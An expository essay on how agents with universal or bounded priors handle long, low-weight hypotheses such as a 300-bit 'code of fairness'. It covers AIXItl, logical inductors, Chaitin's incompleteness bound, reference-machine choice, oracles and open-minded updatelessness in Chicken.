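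AIXItl thus omits policies rather than hypotheses about the world. With l at 100, it has no program that contains the 300-bit code. A shorter program could search for the code while running, but it would not find it in a reasonable number of steps. If the opponent published the code, the program could still read it from the agent's observations and use it. AIXItl can also pass over a good action because no program can justify it in time. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may act well but take unreasonably long to justify a high enough claim.

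### Logical inductors and early policies

*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a reasoner that adds new strategies on a schedule. This reasoner, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will print, and revises them day by day as it computes. The probabilities work like market prices for bets on the statements, which efficient programs called traders buy and sell. The inductor sets the prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

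To build a logical inductor, the paper lists all the traders in order. Trader k makes no trades before day k, and from then on its trades have a total weight of 2^-k. Each day the inductor looks for prices at which the whole mixture of traders can gain almost nothing, however the open statements turn out. Trader 300 is therefore absent for 299 days and then enters with a weight of 2^-300. If its profits could keep growing forever, the mixture would eventually profit too, so the prices have to adjust to the pattern the trader exploits.

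This can take a long time. By the inequalities in the proof, trader 300 with a budget of one dollar could win about 10^91 dollars before the guarantee forces the prices to change. If it doubles its money with every bet, it reaches that amount after about 303 wins, much as the code of fairness needs 300 one-bit replies to reach even odds. The paper also proves that no computable function can give, for every provable statement, a day by which the inductor will be confident of it. Such a function would let a computer decide which statements are provable, which is impossible.

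An updateless agent that reasons like this has to choose a day on which to fix its policy. Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) proposes running the inductor to an early stage and using its beliefs then to choose a policy, which specifies how to use the inductor's later beliefs. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. If the inductor cannot compute the digit by the early stage, it gives both results about the same probability, and the agent chooses a policy of paying. The agent may know the digit by the time it has to pay, but it still follows the policy.

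If the agent chooses its policy earlier, it can treat more digits as uncertain, but its beliefs are cruder. Demski regards this as a trade-off: to accept muggings over easier digits, the agent must take crazier possibilities seriously. He offers no principle for choosing the stage. A commenter on *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* rules out choosing at the very beginning, because the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognize such problems. Another commenter says that an agent that fixes its policy too early may give control to beings that we don't think exist, while one that waits too long may miss the benefits of coordinating with other agents.

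A trader that enters after the early stage has no effect on the choice of policy. In a separable decision this may do little harm, because the policy can be to take whichever action is best according to the agent's later beliefs. The agent can then respond to a code it had not discovered when it chose the policy. In a linked decision, the agent may choose at the early stage to stand firm whatever it later learns about the opponent. A hypothesis that was missing at that stage then has no effect on the decision, whereas an ideal prior would have given it a weight of 2^-300.

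### Approximations that need not agree

Critics object that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary reference machine and that nobody can compute it. Its defenders answer the first objection by saying that priors based on different machines make the same predictions in the long run, and the second by saying that a reasoner can use a computable approximation. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers at once.

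The argument relies on a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable prior p, one can build a binary sequence that begins with 0 and continues at each place with the symbol that is less probable under p, given the symbols so far. The sequence is computable because p is. Each symbol after the first has probability at most one half under p, so the whole sequence has probability 0. Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence, whereas the ideal universal prior gives each of them some weight.

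The missing hypothesis, "Do the opposite of what p predicts", takes only a little more space to write than a program for p. But generating the sequence requires running p at every step, so this hypothesis always takes longer to compute than the agent's own predictions. The argument also applies to an agent that keeps raising its limits on length and time, because a predictor that follows such a schedule is still computable.

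Two approximations may rule out different sequences. Neth cites a result by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives some probability to an event that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they learn from the same evidence. Two bargainers with such priors could watch the same opponent forever and never agree about it. Neth considers requiring all approximations to rule out the same events. This would restore agreement, but all of them would then rule out some computable patterns in advance.

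Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior in any meaningful sense. The doubt seems justified for an agent that will never run the code of fairness, because it will act the same way after any number of replies whether we credit it with a belief of 2^-300 in the code or none. This counts against a defender's possible response that the ideal prior represents the agent's real beliefs and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting them.

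### Unawareness as unfinished computation

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that expected value is poorly suited to comparing the overall consequences of acts when we can't conceive of many relevant futures. Insights that reversed our judgments in the past are evidence that more such insights will come. In August 2026, Ben West replied in *Unawareness as a computational constraint* that much of this unawareness is a lack of time to think.

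In West's example, someone knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days in factory farms per calorie they provide. An argument that campaigns against beef therefore increase the number of such days gives this person no new evidence. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn the conclusion, but a real one may have to revise its estimate because it had never combined the two facts. Similarly, the agent with 320 fitting replies in its memory has the data that identify the code but has not done the computation.

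Let v be the current estimate of how much better act A is than act B, and let V* be the estimate after unlimited reflection. West assumes that successive estimates form a martingale, meaning that the expected value of the next estimate always equals the current one. If the agent could foresee that more thought would lower v, it should lower v now. Otherwise, a bookmaker who knew how the agent's thinking would go could make money from the agent.

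Changes in a martingale may go either way and are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. West defines R as the expected sum of the squares of all future changes. R is then also the variance of V* around v. Cantelli's inequality, a general result about how often a quantity falls far to one side of its average, limits the probability that unlimited thought would reverse the ranking:

P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

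The probability is at most one half if v equals the square root of R, at most 10 percent if v is three times that, and at most about 1 percent if v is ten times that.

The agent has to estimate R from the changes it has seen so far. The estimate falls when changes get smaller and rises again after an unexpectedly large one. West assumes that people tend to think first of the considerations they believe are most important. Someone choosing between two research projects starts with how useful the results would be, and only much later wonders which project would impress their friend Bob. If Bob later becomes an influential politician, impressing him may turn out to have mattered most, but West says the person was right to consider it last given what they knew.

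West finds a practical example of this in chess, where unlimited computation would reveal every consequence of a move. A naive player may capture a pawn with a bishop without noticing that the knight is pinned. The chess engine Stockfish determines when to stop searching partly by how often its preferred move has changed. In West's example, it switches from a knight move to a bishop move in the 16th round of its search and extends the search. It switches back in the 18th round and stops in the 20th because the knight move has been its choice for three rounds.

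Jim Buhler asked in reply whether the analogy would still apply if a player didn't know where the opponent's pieces were. West answered that Cantelli's inequality would still hold, but that the analogy would be weaker if the stopping rule worked only with finely tuned settings. He suggested testing this by running an engine with different settings. Pedro Afonso objected that engines judge positions well because they have learned from many similar games, and can fail badly in unfamiliar ones. West agreed that the estimate of R depends on such experience, though the inequality does not.

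Afonso's objection identifies the weak point, which is long hypotheses. If an agent's estimate changes often while it searches up to 40 bits and hardly at all between 40 and 100, it will conclude that R is small. But reaching 300 bits takes 2^200 times as much work as it has done so far, and its record gives no evidence of what it would find there. Before any replies arrive, a small R is reasonable, because the code is almost certainly false. After 320 fitting replies, the code would reverse the agent's judgment, but the agent can't know this without running it.

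R also has to be finite. De Blanc's theorem implies that an agent with a universal prior and unbounded utility has no well-defined expected utilities, so V* may not exist. The result on logical inductors means that no general rule can determine how long an agent must think before its estimates settle. West does not promise that R will be small, and says that someone who discovers a radically new consideration every day should expect to stay confused.

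### Computing power and strange worlds

Limited computation might also give an updateless agent a reason not to think about Lizard World, the imaginary world that rewards it for acting like an updating agent. A commenter on Demski's defense of open-minded updatelessness argues that many worlds are more probable than Lizard World and easier to analyze, so the agent gains more by thinking about those. If the lizards have about as much computing power as we do, they probably won't use it on us, so we have even less reason to think about them. If they have vastly more, we can't work out what they would do, so they have no reason to try to influence us.

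The commenter allows that it might be right to consider every strange hypothesis in a world where someone could run the universal prior in full. Otherwise, the commenter expects only a narrow set of possibilities to matter to an updateless agent, such as games with other people on the same planet.

The first step applies Solomonoff's betting rule to thinking, but that rule assumes that all prizes are equal. A strange world may offer a prize large enough to make up for its low probability and the computation needed to consider it. The argument is also weaker against worlds that the agent can describe in a sentence than against those it would have to simulate in detail. For example, an agent can work out what "reward whoever acts as an updating agent would" recommends without simulating a world that follows this rule.

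Another commenter wondered whether agents with computable approximations would deliberately exclude hypotheses that require a lot of computation, and guessed that it would depend on the case. Demski suggests that because a bounded agent can believe in only finitely many specific connections between its acts and other worlds at one time, some bounded forms of updatelessness may limit these connections automatically.

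### Naming what the search has missed

An agent that has searched programs of up to 100 bits can specify exactly which ones it has left out, namely every longer program and the shorter ones that have not finished running. It can recognize a member of this class and calculate how much computation continuing the search would take. If somebody shows it the code of fairness, the program's length gives an upper limit on K(h), and so a rough minimum for the hypothesis's prior weight. The agent therefore doesn't need a new prior, unlike someone who was unaware of the code.

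The agent can also ask how likely further search is to succeed. Grace Solomonoff reports a question from Ray Solomonoff's notes: after T seconds without finding a shorter description of some data, what is the chance of finding one in the next t seconds? One answer he considered was t/T. By that rule, an agent that has searched for a year without success has about a 1 in 30 million chance of succeeding in the next second.

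As with any catch-all, the agent can't use a probability for the whole class to work out what to demand from its opponent. But that probability can give it a reason to buy more computing time, ask the opponent to publish its code, or delay an irreversible commitment. The chess beginner who has never heard of *en passant* may also suspect that there are rules she doesn't know, but she has no procedure that would eventually produce this one and no estimate of how long that would take.

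## Whether there are concepts without a short encoding

The code of fairness takes 300 bits to describe only because the example stipulates it. Premise 1 says that a hypothesis with a long description has negligible weight. If every concept that could matter had a short encoding, this premise would be true but would rarely apply. A concept here is anything a program can write out or apply, such as a number, a table or a rule for judging demands. Concepts without a short encoding certainly exist, but it is harder to say whether anyone could identify one and whether one could ever matter to a decision.

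### Most concepts are long

There are 2^k binary strings of length k, so the number of strings shorter than n bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n-1) = 2^n - 1

Each program describes at most one concept, so fewer than 2^n concepts have descriptions shorter than n bits. There are infinitely many whole numbers, so for any n, all but finitely many of them need at least n bits.

Suppose a code of fairness is a list of 1,000 possible demands with a verdict on each, acceptable or not. There are 2^1,000 such codes, and fewer than 2^300 of them have a description shorter than 300 bits. If someone drew up a code by tossing a coin for each demand, the probability of getting one of these would be below 2^-700. This bound holds on every reference machine because it depends only on the number of short strings. But the codes people follow don't come from coin tosses. For example, a few words are enough to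 describe a code that rejects every demand above one half.

### Identifying one

Trying to name a concept that has no short description leads to a paradox. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, measures description length in English syllables. Only finitely many phrases have 20 syllables or fewer, so some numbers have no description that short, and one of them is the smallest. But "the smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less" describes it in 19 syllables. Bertrand Russell published the paradox and credited it to G. G. Berry, as Chaitin recounts in the lecture *The Berry Paradox* (1993).

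The contradiction disappears if descriptions have to be programs. "The smallest number with no program shorter than a million bits" picks out a definite number, but the phrase isn't a program. Turning it into one would require a general method for finding out which of the shorter programs ever print a number and stop, and no such method exists. The number therefore has no short encoding, even though a short English phrase describes it.

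We can't tell from a name of this kind which number it refers to. Chaitin showed that we can prove that a particular number has no program shorter than a given length only if that length is below some limit. His proof adapts Berry's phrase.

1. Choose a formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to check any proof.
2. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order of size. It stops at the first valid proof that some number needs at least N bits, and prints that number.
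3. This program has to contain the proof checker, which takes c bits, and the number N, which takes about log2 N bits.
4. If N is greater than c + log2 N, the program is shorter than N bits, yet it prints a number that supposedly needs at least N. A system that proves only true statements therefore contains no such proof.

If c is 10,000 bits, the limit is about 10,014 bits. *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) notes that the argument differs from the paradox because the program prints the first suitable number it finds while searching through proofs, which need not be the smallest.

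*Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) roughly estimates that the limit on provable complexity is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of formal system and programming language. If someone tosses a coin a million times, the chance that the results have a description shorter than 100,000 bits is below 2^-900,000. Yet nobody can prove in standard arithmetic or set theory that no such description exists. Stronger axioms help only in proportion to their length. Chaitin found that it takes about N bits of axioms to prove that an N-bit program is the shortest for its output.

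An agent can therefore show that a hypothesis is simple by presenting a short program, but it usually can't show that a hypothesis is complex. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't recognize them, but a short program prints them. Someone who gives a particular hypothesis a weight of 2^-1,000,000 is relying on not having found a shorter program. For the code of fairness, 300 bits is well below the estimated limit, so Chaitin's theorem may allow a proof that no shorter program exists. But the proof would have to rule out every shorter program, including those that run forever.

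### Adding a concept to the language

Any single concept has a short encoding if the reference machine has a short command for it. Suppose the ordinary type of opponent takes 40 bits to describe and the type with the code of fairness takes 340, of which 300 spell out the code. Suppose also that a programmer builds a new machine. If a program begins with 0, the new machine runs the rest as the old one would. If it begins with 1, the new machine still runs the rest that way but also accepts a four-bit command that stands for the code.

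| Type of opponent | Bits on the old machine | Bits on the new machine | Odds against the ordinary type on the new machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40 | 41 | |
| Follows the code of fairness | 340 | 45 | 1 to 16 |
| Follows some other 300-bit code | 340 | 341 | 1 to 2^300 |

On the new machine, four replies that fit the code are enough to make the odds even, instead of 300.

The programmer can't give every concept a short encoding at once. The weights add up to at most 1, so on any machine no more than 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,024 or more. A machine could have commands for a thousand codes of fairness, but each command would need a name of about ten bits, and the encodings of nearly all other codes of fairness would be as long as before.

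*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* presents description length as an absolute and objective measure of information, because changing the language changes the length by at most a constant. But for a 300-bit concept, that constant can be as large as the whole length, so the prior weight of a concept like fairness isn't objectively negligible.

One might object that the new machine is rigged. An interpreter that lets the old machine simulate the new one has to contain the code, so it takes about 300 bits. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests calling a machine natural if it has a short interpreter on some agreed reference machine, and regards machines with extreme biases as pathological. The new machine is unnatural by this test. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* replies that the test only moves the choice to the agreed machine. The new machine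 would pass if everyone had agreed on it from the start.

The test does help with larger gaps. Suppose two machines can imitate each other with interpreters of 5,000 bits in total. Switching between them changes the difference in length between two hypotheses by at most 5,000 bits. This could reverse a gap of 300 bits, but a gap of a million bits would stay close to a million. A typical million-bit table therefore has negligible prior weight on all machines that can imitate one another with interpreters this short.

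*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) notes that the choice of reference machine may encode what an observer already knows. It also explores a more objective choice, in which the universe itself is the reference machine and a message's complexity is measured by the volume of the smallest physical device that can compute it. If the machine does encode someone's knowledge, it can also reflect what that person has never considered. A designer who has never thought of the code of fairness can't give the machine a command for it, so the agent's low weight for the code results from the designer's unawareness.

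#### Which concepts people find short

People also seem to have a language in which some concepts are shorter than others. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) tested whether the length of a concept's shortest logical formula predicts how hard it is to learn. The 215 participants saw drawings of amoebas that differed in three or four two-valued features, such as the size and shading of the nuclei. A screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, with the members of an invented species in the upper half and the rest in the lower half. Participants then had to say, for each amoeba in turn, whether it belonged to the species.

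Feldman measured a formula's length by counting how many times features appear in it. "Large and shaded, or large and unshaded" reduces to "large", which has length 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" can't be shortened, so its length is 4. The experiment covered 41 logically different types of species in six families. People made more mistakes on species with longer formulas and did better when the species was the smaller of the two groups on the screen. Together, the two factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

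In one family, each species has four of the eight possible amoebas. The shortest formulas for its six types have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which matches the order of difficulty that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found in 1961. In *Categorization Under Complexity* (2002), Fass and Feldman tested regular and highly irregular categories in two dimensions and again found that description length affects how easily people learn a category.

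These formulas are much shorter than a 300-bit code, and Feldman chose the features used to build them. If the participants had a single word for "large exactly when shaded", that species might be as easy to learn as "large". The results are evidence that people find longer concepts harder to learn, but we can't tell from them at what length, if any, people become unable to conceive of a concept.

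### Length before and after learning

A concept that has a long encoding before an agent sees any data can have a short one once the agent has learned something related. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines conditional complexity K(x|y) in the standard way, as the length of the shortest program that outputs x when the machine also receives y. If y is a book that contains an encoding of the concept of fairness, a 20-bit program may be enough to find the right page and copy the encoding. The building blocks that shorten a search work similarly.

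The prior weight of a hypothesis depends only on its length, so reading the book doesn't change it. But the prior also contains the hypothesis that the opponent follows whatever code is in the book, which doesn't need to spell out the code. Suppose that this hypothesis is 20 bits longer than that of an ordinary opponent, and that both give the same tiny probability to the actual text of the book. That probability cancels, so after the agent reads the book, the odds of the code-following hypothesis relative to the ordinary one are still 2^-20, or about one in a million. Twenty one-bit replies that follow the code make the odds even. The agent never needs the hypothesis that spells out all 300 bits, because once it has read the book, the hypothesis that refers to the book makes the same predictions about the opponent.

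An updateless agent benefits too, since the shorter hypothesis had its weight from the beginning. Suppose the agent decides in advance what to demand if it reads this particular text, and the decision matters only in worlds where the book contains that text. The stakes then have to favor the code by about a million to one, instead of 10^90 to one. But if the agent must make its demand without reading anything, each particular code is as improbable as before.

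### Pointing at a place in the universe

A long concept may have a much shorter description if someone, somewhere, will think of it. Suppose the universe follows computable laws from a simple starting state. A program can then specify the concept in three parts: the laws and starting state, the address of a place where someone has the concept in mind or on paper, and a rule for reading it off. The concept's shortest description can't be longer than the total length of these parts plus a constant.

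The address takes about 817 bits. The observable universe is roughly 9 × 10^26 meters across, and the Planck length, often taken as the smallest meaningful distance, is about 1.6 × 10^-35 meters. Each of the three spatial coordinates has about 5 × 10^61 possible values, so each takes 205 bits to specify. The age of the universe is about 8 × 10^60 units of Planck time, so the time coordinate takes another 202 bits.

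Nobody knows how long the other two parts are. If each takes 1,000 bits, the ceiling is about 2,800 bits. The method can't shorten a 300-bit code, which is already shorter than the address alone. But a legal code that fills a book of 125,000 characters, or a million bits, would have a description of under 3,000 bits if it exists anywhere in such a universe. Nobody has to be thinking of the code, since the program could point to the hardware of an opponent that follows it.

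This is consistent with the counting argument. There are only about 2^817 addresses, so for a given set of laws and reading rule, at most that many concepts can get a short encoding this way. Nearly all of the million-bit concepts will never occur to anyone.

Work on anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own place in the world, uses a similar construction, in which a program simulates a world and then extracts one observer's experiences. It is doubtful whether the shortest program for someone's experiences has these separate parts, but the upper limit on the description's length still holds, because a shorter program of another kind would only reduce that length.

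#### Chance events

A more important objection is that the laws may not determine who thinks of what. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, argues that the universe as a whole may have a very short description. If the Schrödinger equation, the basic law of quantum mechanics, always holds, then the equation and a simple starting state specify everything. But "everything" then includes a great many branches with different histories, such as one in which the Earth forms a meter further north than in another. Describing a single branch takes an enormous amount of information. If the universe has only one history, with truly random quantum events, that information is part of the universe itself, and every measurement of a particle's spin adds one bit.

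Suppose a physicist measures the spins of a million atoms and writes down the results. The page has an 817-bit address, but the program must also specify the branch in which the physicist got these results, which almost certainly takes about a million bits. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?* replies to Tegmark that science may be concerned with the information in the one branch we perceive rather than the small total for all branches.

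A program that points to a concept doesn't need to specify every chance event in the history of its branch. If the concept turns up somewhere in a fraction q of all branches, weighted by their probability, the coding theorem implies that chance adds only about log2(1/q) bits. A code of fairness found in one branch in a thousand needs about ten extra bits, however many random events led to its invention. The million spin results take a million bits because q is 2^-1,000,000. The upper limit on encoding length therefore varies by concept. It is low for concepts that many histories would lead to, but a concept that depends on a long series of accidents can need an encoding as long as the series.

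Even without chance events, the ceiling doesn't settle whether a long concept matters. A weight of 2^-817, about 10^-246, is far smaller than 2^-300. If both types of opponent live in the same universe, the bits for the laws cancel when the agent compares them, but the address and reading rule still lower the weight of the type that needs them. An agent that must commit in advance would ignore a hypothesis with so little weight at any ordinary stakes. The ceiling is more useful to an agent that can wait for evidence. With a ceiling of 2,800 bits, the million-bit legal code reaches even odds with a much simpler rival after at most about 2,800 one-bit observations, instead of about a million.

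### Events that no finite description captures

The economics paper *Undescribable Events* (Al-Najjar, Anderlini and Felli, 2003) models events that people understand but can't describe in advance. One example is hard-core pornography, which the US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart declined to define, saying "I know it when I see it". Another is the granting of tenure, for which universities can't write an exact rule.

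In the model, an infinite list of yes-or-no features describes each possible state of the world, but a contract can mention only finitely many features. Two people who dislike risk want to insure each other. One earns an extra unit of income if an event Z happens, and the other earns it if Z doesn't. Both know the probability of Z, and a court could tell afterward whether Z had happened. If the two people could write "if Z happens" in the contract, they could remove all the risk.

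In effect, a coin toss for each state decides whether it belongs to Z. Half of all states then belong to Z, and so do half of the states that fit any finite description that has positive probability. Meeting a contract's finite list of conditions therefore doesn't change the probability of Z. The best finite contract specifies no payments, which is the same as having no contract.

The two people act as if they had never thought of Z, even though they give it a probability of one half. Al-Najjar and colleagues distinguish this from unforeseen contingencies, where people don't know what might happen. It also differs from de facto unawareness, which comes from a tiny weight.

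Combining two features into one doesn't change the result, because every finite description in the old language remains finite in the new one. Adding Z as a feature would change the result, but nobody could define Z in the old language. Universal machines are different, since each can simulate any other with a finite interpreter.

The model requires an unusual kind of probability. Normally, if an event consists of infinitely many separate cases that one can list, its probability is the sum of the cases' probabilities. Here there are only as many states as whole numbers, and each has a probability of 0, yet together they have a probability of 1. Al-Najjar and colleagues prove that some such departure from the usual rule is necessary. Anderlini and Felli (1994), in *Incomplete written contracts*, had already studied contracts that must work like algorithms, but with a continuum of states and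 ordinary probabilities. In that setting, finite contracts can come as close as one likes to the ideal one, as long as small changes in outcomes cause only small changes in utility.

A universal prior follows the ordinary rules of probability, so any event in an agent's stream of observations has a finite description whose probability of being wrong, under that prior, is as small as we like. The description may be too long to be useful, but an event like Z can't arise.

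### Hypotheses that no program can express

The universal prior does leave out hypotheses that aren't computable. Suppose a visitor brings a box and claims it is a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this, so none can predict all of such a box's answers. In the terms used so far, "the box is a halting oracle" isn't a hypothesis, and its weight is exactly 0.

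Wei Dai argues in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution* (2009) that this problem affects every attempt to define a truly universal prior. Dai takes any probability distribution P and considers the first object, in alphabetical order, whose probability under P is less than 1 in 3↑↑↑3. That phrase is a short description of the object, so a prior that favors everything with a short description should give the object a much higher probability. P doesn't, and the same argument works against any replacement for P.

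Dai's *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* adds an argument based on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal system can't define truth for its own statements. If the prior used descriptions in some richer logic instead of programs, it could include halting oracles. But the prior would still give zero probability to an alien's claim to have a device that decides the truth of every statement in that logic. Dai thinks a person would give the claim a small but positive probability.

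One commenter objected to the Berry argument, saying that Dai's phrase doesn't count as a description because nobody can use it to compute the object. Dai asked how anyone could rule out uncomputable physics that would let someone build a machine to find the object. Another commenter suggested that the alien's device should be inconceivable, since it would have to answer questions about its own answers. Dai replied that the device only has to judge statements in the logic, which can't describe the device.

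#### Matching every computable predictor

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a different reply in the 2009 discussion, arguing that the universal prior doesn't have to assume the universe is computable, because its purpose is to predict the universe as well as any computable method can. If a person's reasoning about oracles is computable, the prior already contains a program that reasons the same way.

The guarantee relies on the same inequality as Solomonoff's bound: the universal prior gives any series of observations at least 2^-K(ν) times the probability that a computable predictor ν gives it. This holds whatever produced the observations, even an oracle. If each predictor's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the universal prior can never fall more than K(ν) bits behind ν. A 300-bit predictor built on the assumption that the oracle exists can therefore gain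 at most 300 bits over the universal prior, however many questions are asked.

Dai accepted this for computable probabilities but argued that a person can also reason with probabilities that nobody can compute. Dai's example is a game in which a player bets each round on the next symbol in a sequence. The sequence consists of runs of 1s, each followed by a 0, and the lengths of the runs are the busy beaver numbers BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. BB(n) is the largest number that a simple computing machine with n internal states can produce before it stops, and it grows faster than any computable function. A bet on 1 always pays 2^-100, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next symbol is 0 and nothing otherwise.

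The runs soon become so long that always betting on 1 earns far more than 1 per run. A person who knows the rule can prove this without being able to compute where any run ends. An agent with a universal prior bets on 0 whenever it thinks the probability of a 0 is above 2^-100. It does this at rounds with a short description given what came before, such as when the current run becomes twice as long as the last one, and gives up 2^-100 each time. It also misses the actual end of each later run, which takes more than 100 bits to describe even given the earlier ones. These losses recur in every run, so they add up without limit.

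The person in this game already knows the rule, and Dai doesn't explain how someone could learn it from the symbols alone. But the example shows that Yudkowsky's guarantee about predictions doesn't extend to all decisions. An error in a probability can be too small to affect the score much and still make the agent repeatedly choose the wrong bet.

#### Zero weight and unawareness

An agent with a universal prior can never come to believe that the visitor's box is an oracle, however many correct answers the box gives. In this respect, the agent is like someone who has never thought of oracles. But its prior contains computable substitutes, such as the hypothesis that the box says "stops" for exactly those programs that stop within 3↑↑↑3 steps. This hypothesis has a short description and agrees with a real oracle about every program except those that stop later. If the box contradicts it, there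 are similar hypotheses with higher limits, so some computable hypothesis always fits the answers so far. The agent can therefore learn to rely on the box.

The agent may also be able to talk about oracles and prove theorems about them, because a short program can manipulate the definition. So the concept of an oracle has a short encoding, even though the prior has no encoding for the claim that a particular box is an oracle. Someone who is unaware of oracles lacks both the concept and the claim.

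When the agent judges a policy, a weight of 0 differs from one of 2^-300 or even 2^-1,000,000, because large enough stakes can make up for any positive weight. The agent gives a weight of 0 to the box being a real oracle, so outcomes that occur only in that case can't affect its choice. To take that possibility into account, the agent would have to replace its prior, as a person does after hearing of the code of fairness for the first time.

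## Whether an agent may revise a weight that was always tiny

An updateless agent that replaces its prior has to decide whether to keep the policies it adopted under the old one. Macé and colleagues propose that it should reconsider them, but only when it has conceived of something new. An agent with a universal prior already gives weight to every computable hypothesis, so this rule seems never to allow it to revise any of those weights.

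### Judging the policy again from the start

When an agent conceives of a new possibility, it can respond in two ways. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one does the following:

1. It works out what prior it should have had at the start, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. The start is the moment from whose viewpoint it decided to be updateless.
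2. It finds the policy with the highest expected utility under that prior, among the policies that fit what it has already done.
3. It follows that policy from then on.

The agent sets the new prior by deciding what it should have been, not by updating on evidence. Suppose Alice is playing Chicken against a predictor and plans always to dare. She has never conceived of a crazy predictor, one that dares whatever she does, until she sees her opponent dare. If she decides that she should have given this type a prior of 1/20, then always daring had an expected utility of −0.5 and swerving had −1. She keeps her plan and crashes, although an updating agent in her position would swerve. If she settles on a prior of 1/2, always daring had an expected utility of −5, so she swerves.

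The closed-minded agent never departs from its earlier plan, which is an advantage. Macé and colleagues still think the approach is clearly undesirable when the old prior left out something important. The plan may also become impossible to carry out. A chess beginner may plan a reply, then discover a rule that forbids it, and her plan includes no alternative. She could fall back on the permitted policy closest to the old one.

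### Opponents who provoke a revision

An open-minded agent gives its opponents a reason to make it aware of new hypotheses. If Alice would revise her prior on the crazy type to 1/2, a normal predictor foresees that daring will make her think of that type and swerve. The predictor therefore dares, and Alice gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have had by refusing to swerve. Macé and colleagues call this exploitation, and they define a second version of open-mindedness that refuses any revision that would allow it. In Chicken, that agent always dares. Under the new prior, its policy has an expected utility of −5, when another policy would have given −1. Macé and colleagues reject this version because it puts avoiding exploitation ahead of expected utility.

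They allow that an open-minded agent might sometimes want to bind itself to a closed-minded policy. Other agents may find such a policy easier to simulate, which makes it a more effective commitment.

In the online discussion, the writer of the original essay on commitment races, in which rivals hurry to bind themselves before the others do, objected that open-mindedness lets the race continue. An opponent could commit to an outlandish threat, expecting the agent to add the threat to its prior on hearing of it and then give in. Jesse Clifton, a co-author of *Open-minded updatelessness*, replied that an agent aware of such opponents from the beginning would also have wanted to give in, so others gain an incentive to tell the agent only things it would have wanted to know at the start. The essay's writer answered that an agent can be consistent in giving in to threats and still be exploitable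 in the ordinary sense.

How well Clifton's reply works depends on the new prior. Opponents can profit by inventing threats if the agent gives every newly conceived threat a weight of one half, but not if it gives each one a weight of 2^-300.

The critic also thought it plausible that opponents would find a reconstructed prior harder to influence than a posterior, because behavior that the prior already allows for causes no revision. A universal prior already allows for every computable threat, so opponents can't exploit an agent that has one by making it aware of new possibilities. But because its prior stays fixed, the agent also crashes into a driver who really is crazy.

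### Two agents who see the same thing

Agent A has always given the crazy type of predictor a weight of 2^-300, while agent B has never conceived of it. Both plan to dare, then see the opponent dare. A has already considered the crazy type, so it keeps its prior and crashes. B now thinks of the crazy type and has to choose a prior. Suppose B follows an example that Macé and colleagues call unrealistic and uses the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to each possibility it has thought of. The normal and crazy types then get one half each, and B swerves.

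Before the dare, A's only reason to act differently from B was an expected loss of about 5 × 10^-90. Afterward the two do opposite things:

| Crazy type before the game | Principle for the new prior | Weight that decides the policy | Act after the dare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1/2 | None needed | 1/2 | Swerve |
| Weight of 2^-300 (agent A) | None needed | 2^-300 | Dare |
| Not conceived of (agent B) | Indifference | 1/2 | Swerve |
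| Not conceived of (agent B) | Description length | 2^-300 | Dare |

An agent that gives the hypothesis a prior weight of 1/2 swerves, while one that gives it 2^-300 crashes. An agent that starts without the hypothesis and discovers it later may swerve.

A juror who has examined an alibi and found it almost worthless should react differently from one who hears of it for the first time. This could justify treating A differently from B if A had a judgment about crazy predictors and B had none. But A's weight came from a formula that counts bits. If A is a finite machine that has never run the program for the crazy type, it has not examined that type, and the comparison with the juror fails.

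The two agents disagree in the earlier comparison because they set their priors by different principles. Macé and colleagues mention simplicity as well as indifference among the principles an agent might use for its new prior. If B measures the crazy type by description length on A's machine, as in the last row of the table, it also arrives at 2^-300, dares and crashes. The order in which the agents became aware of the hypothesis matters only because it let B apply a different principle.

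Indifference is a poor basis for B's swerve, because the weights it gives depend on how B divides up the possibilities. If B distinguishes ten kinds of normal predictor, the crazy type gets 1/11, which is below the threshold of 1/10, and B crashes. Macé and colleagues suggest a slightly more realistic method, in which B considers what evolutionary processes might have shaped its opponents and how often each would produce one that prefers a crash to giving way.

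One argument for description length itself relies on indifference. If all programs of some great length are equally probable, hypotheses that need only a short part of the program come out more probable. Clifton doubts that indifference should be applied to programs, because the result depends on the programming language. He would apply it to whatever is most basic in explaining the world, perhaps the positions and momenta of particles.

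The rule known as reverse Bayesianism requires that the ratios between the probabilities of old, incompatible hypotheses stay the same when an agent becomes aware of a new one. It doesn't restrict the probability of the new hypothesis, so B could assign it 1/2 or 2^-300 and still obey the rule. Macé and colleagues also report an objection to the rule: a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. For example, an agent that first hears of codes of fairness may come to think that opponents in general follow rules more often than it had supposed.

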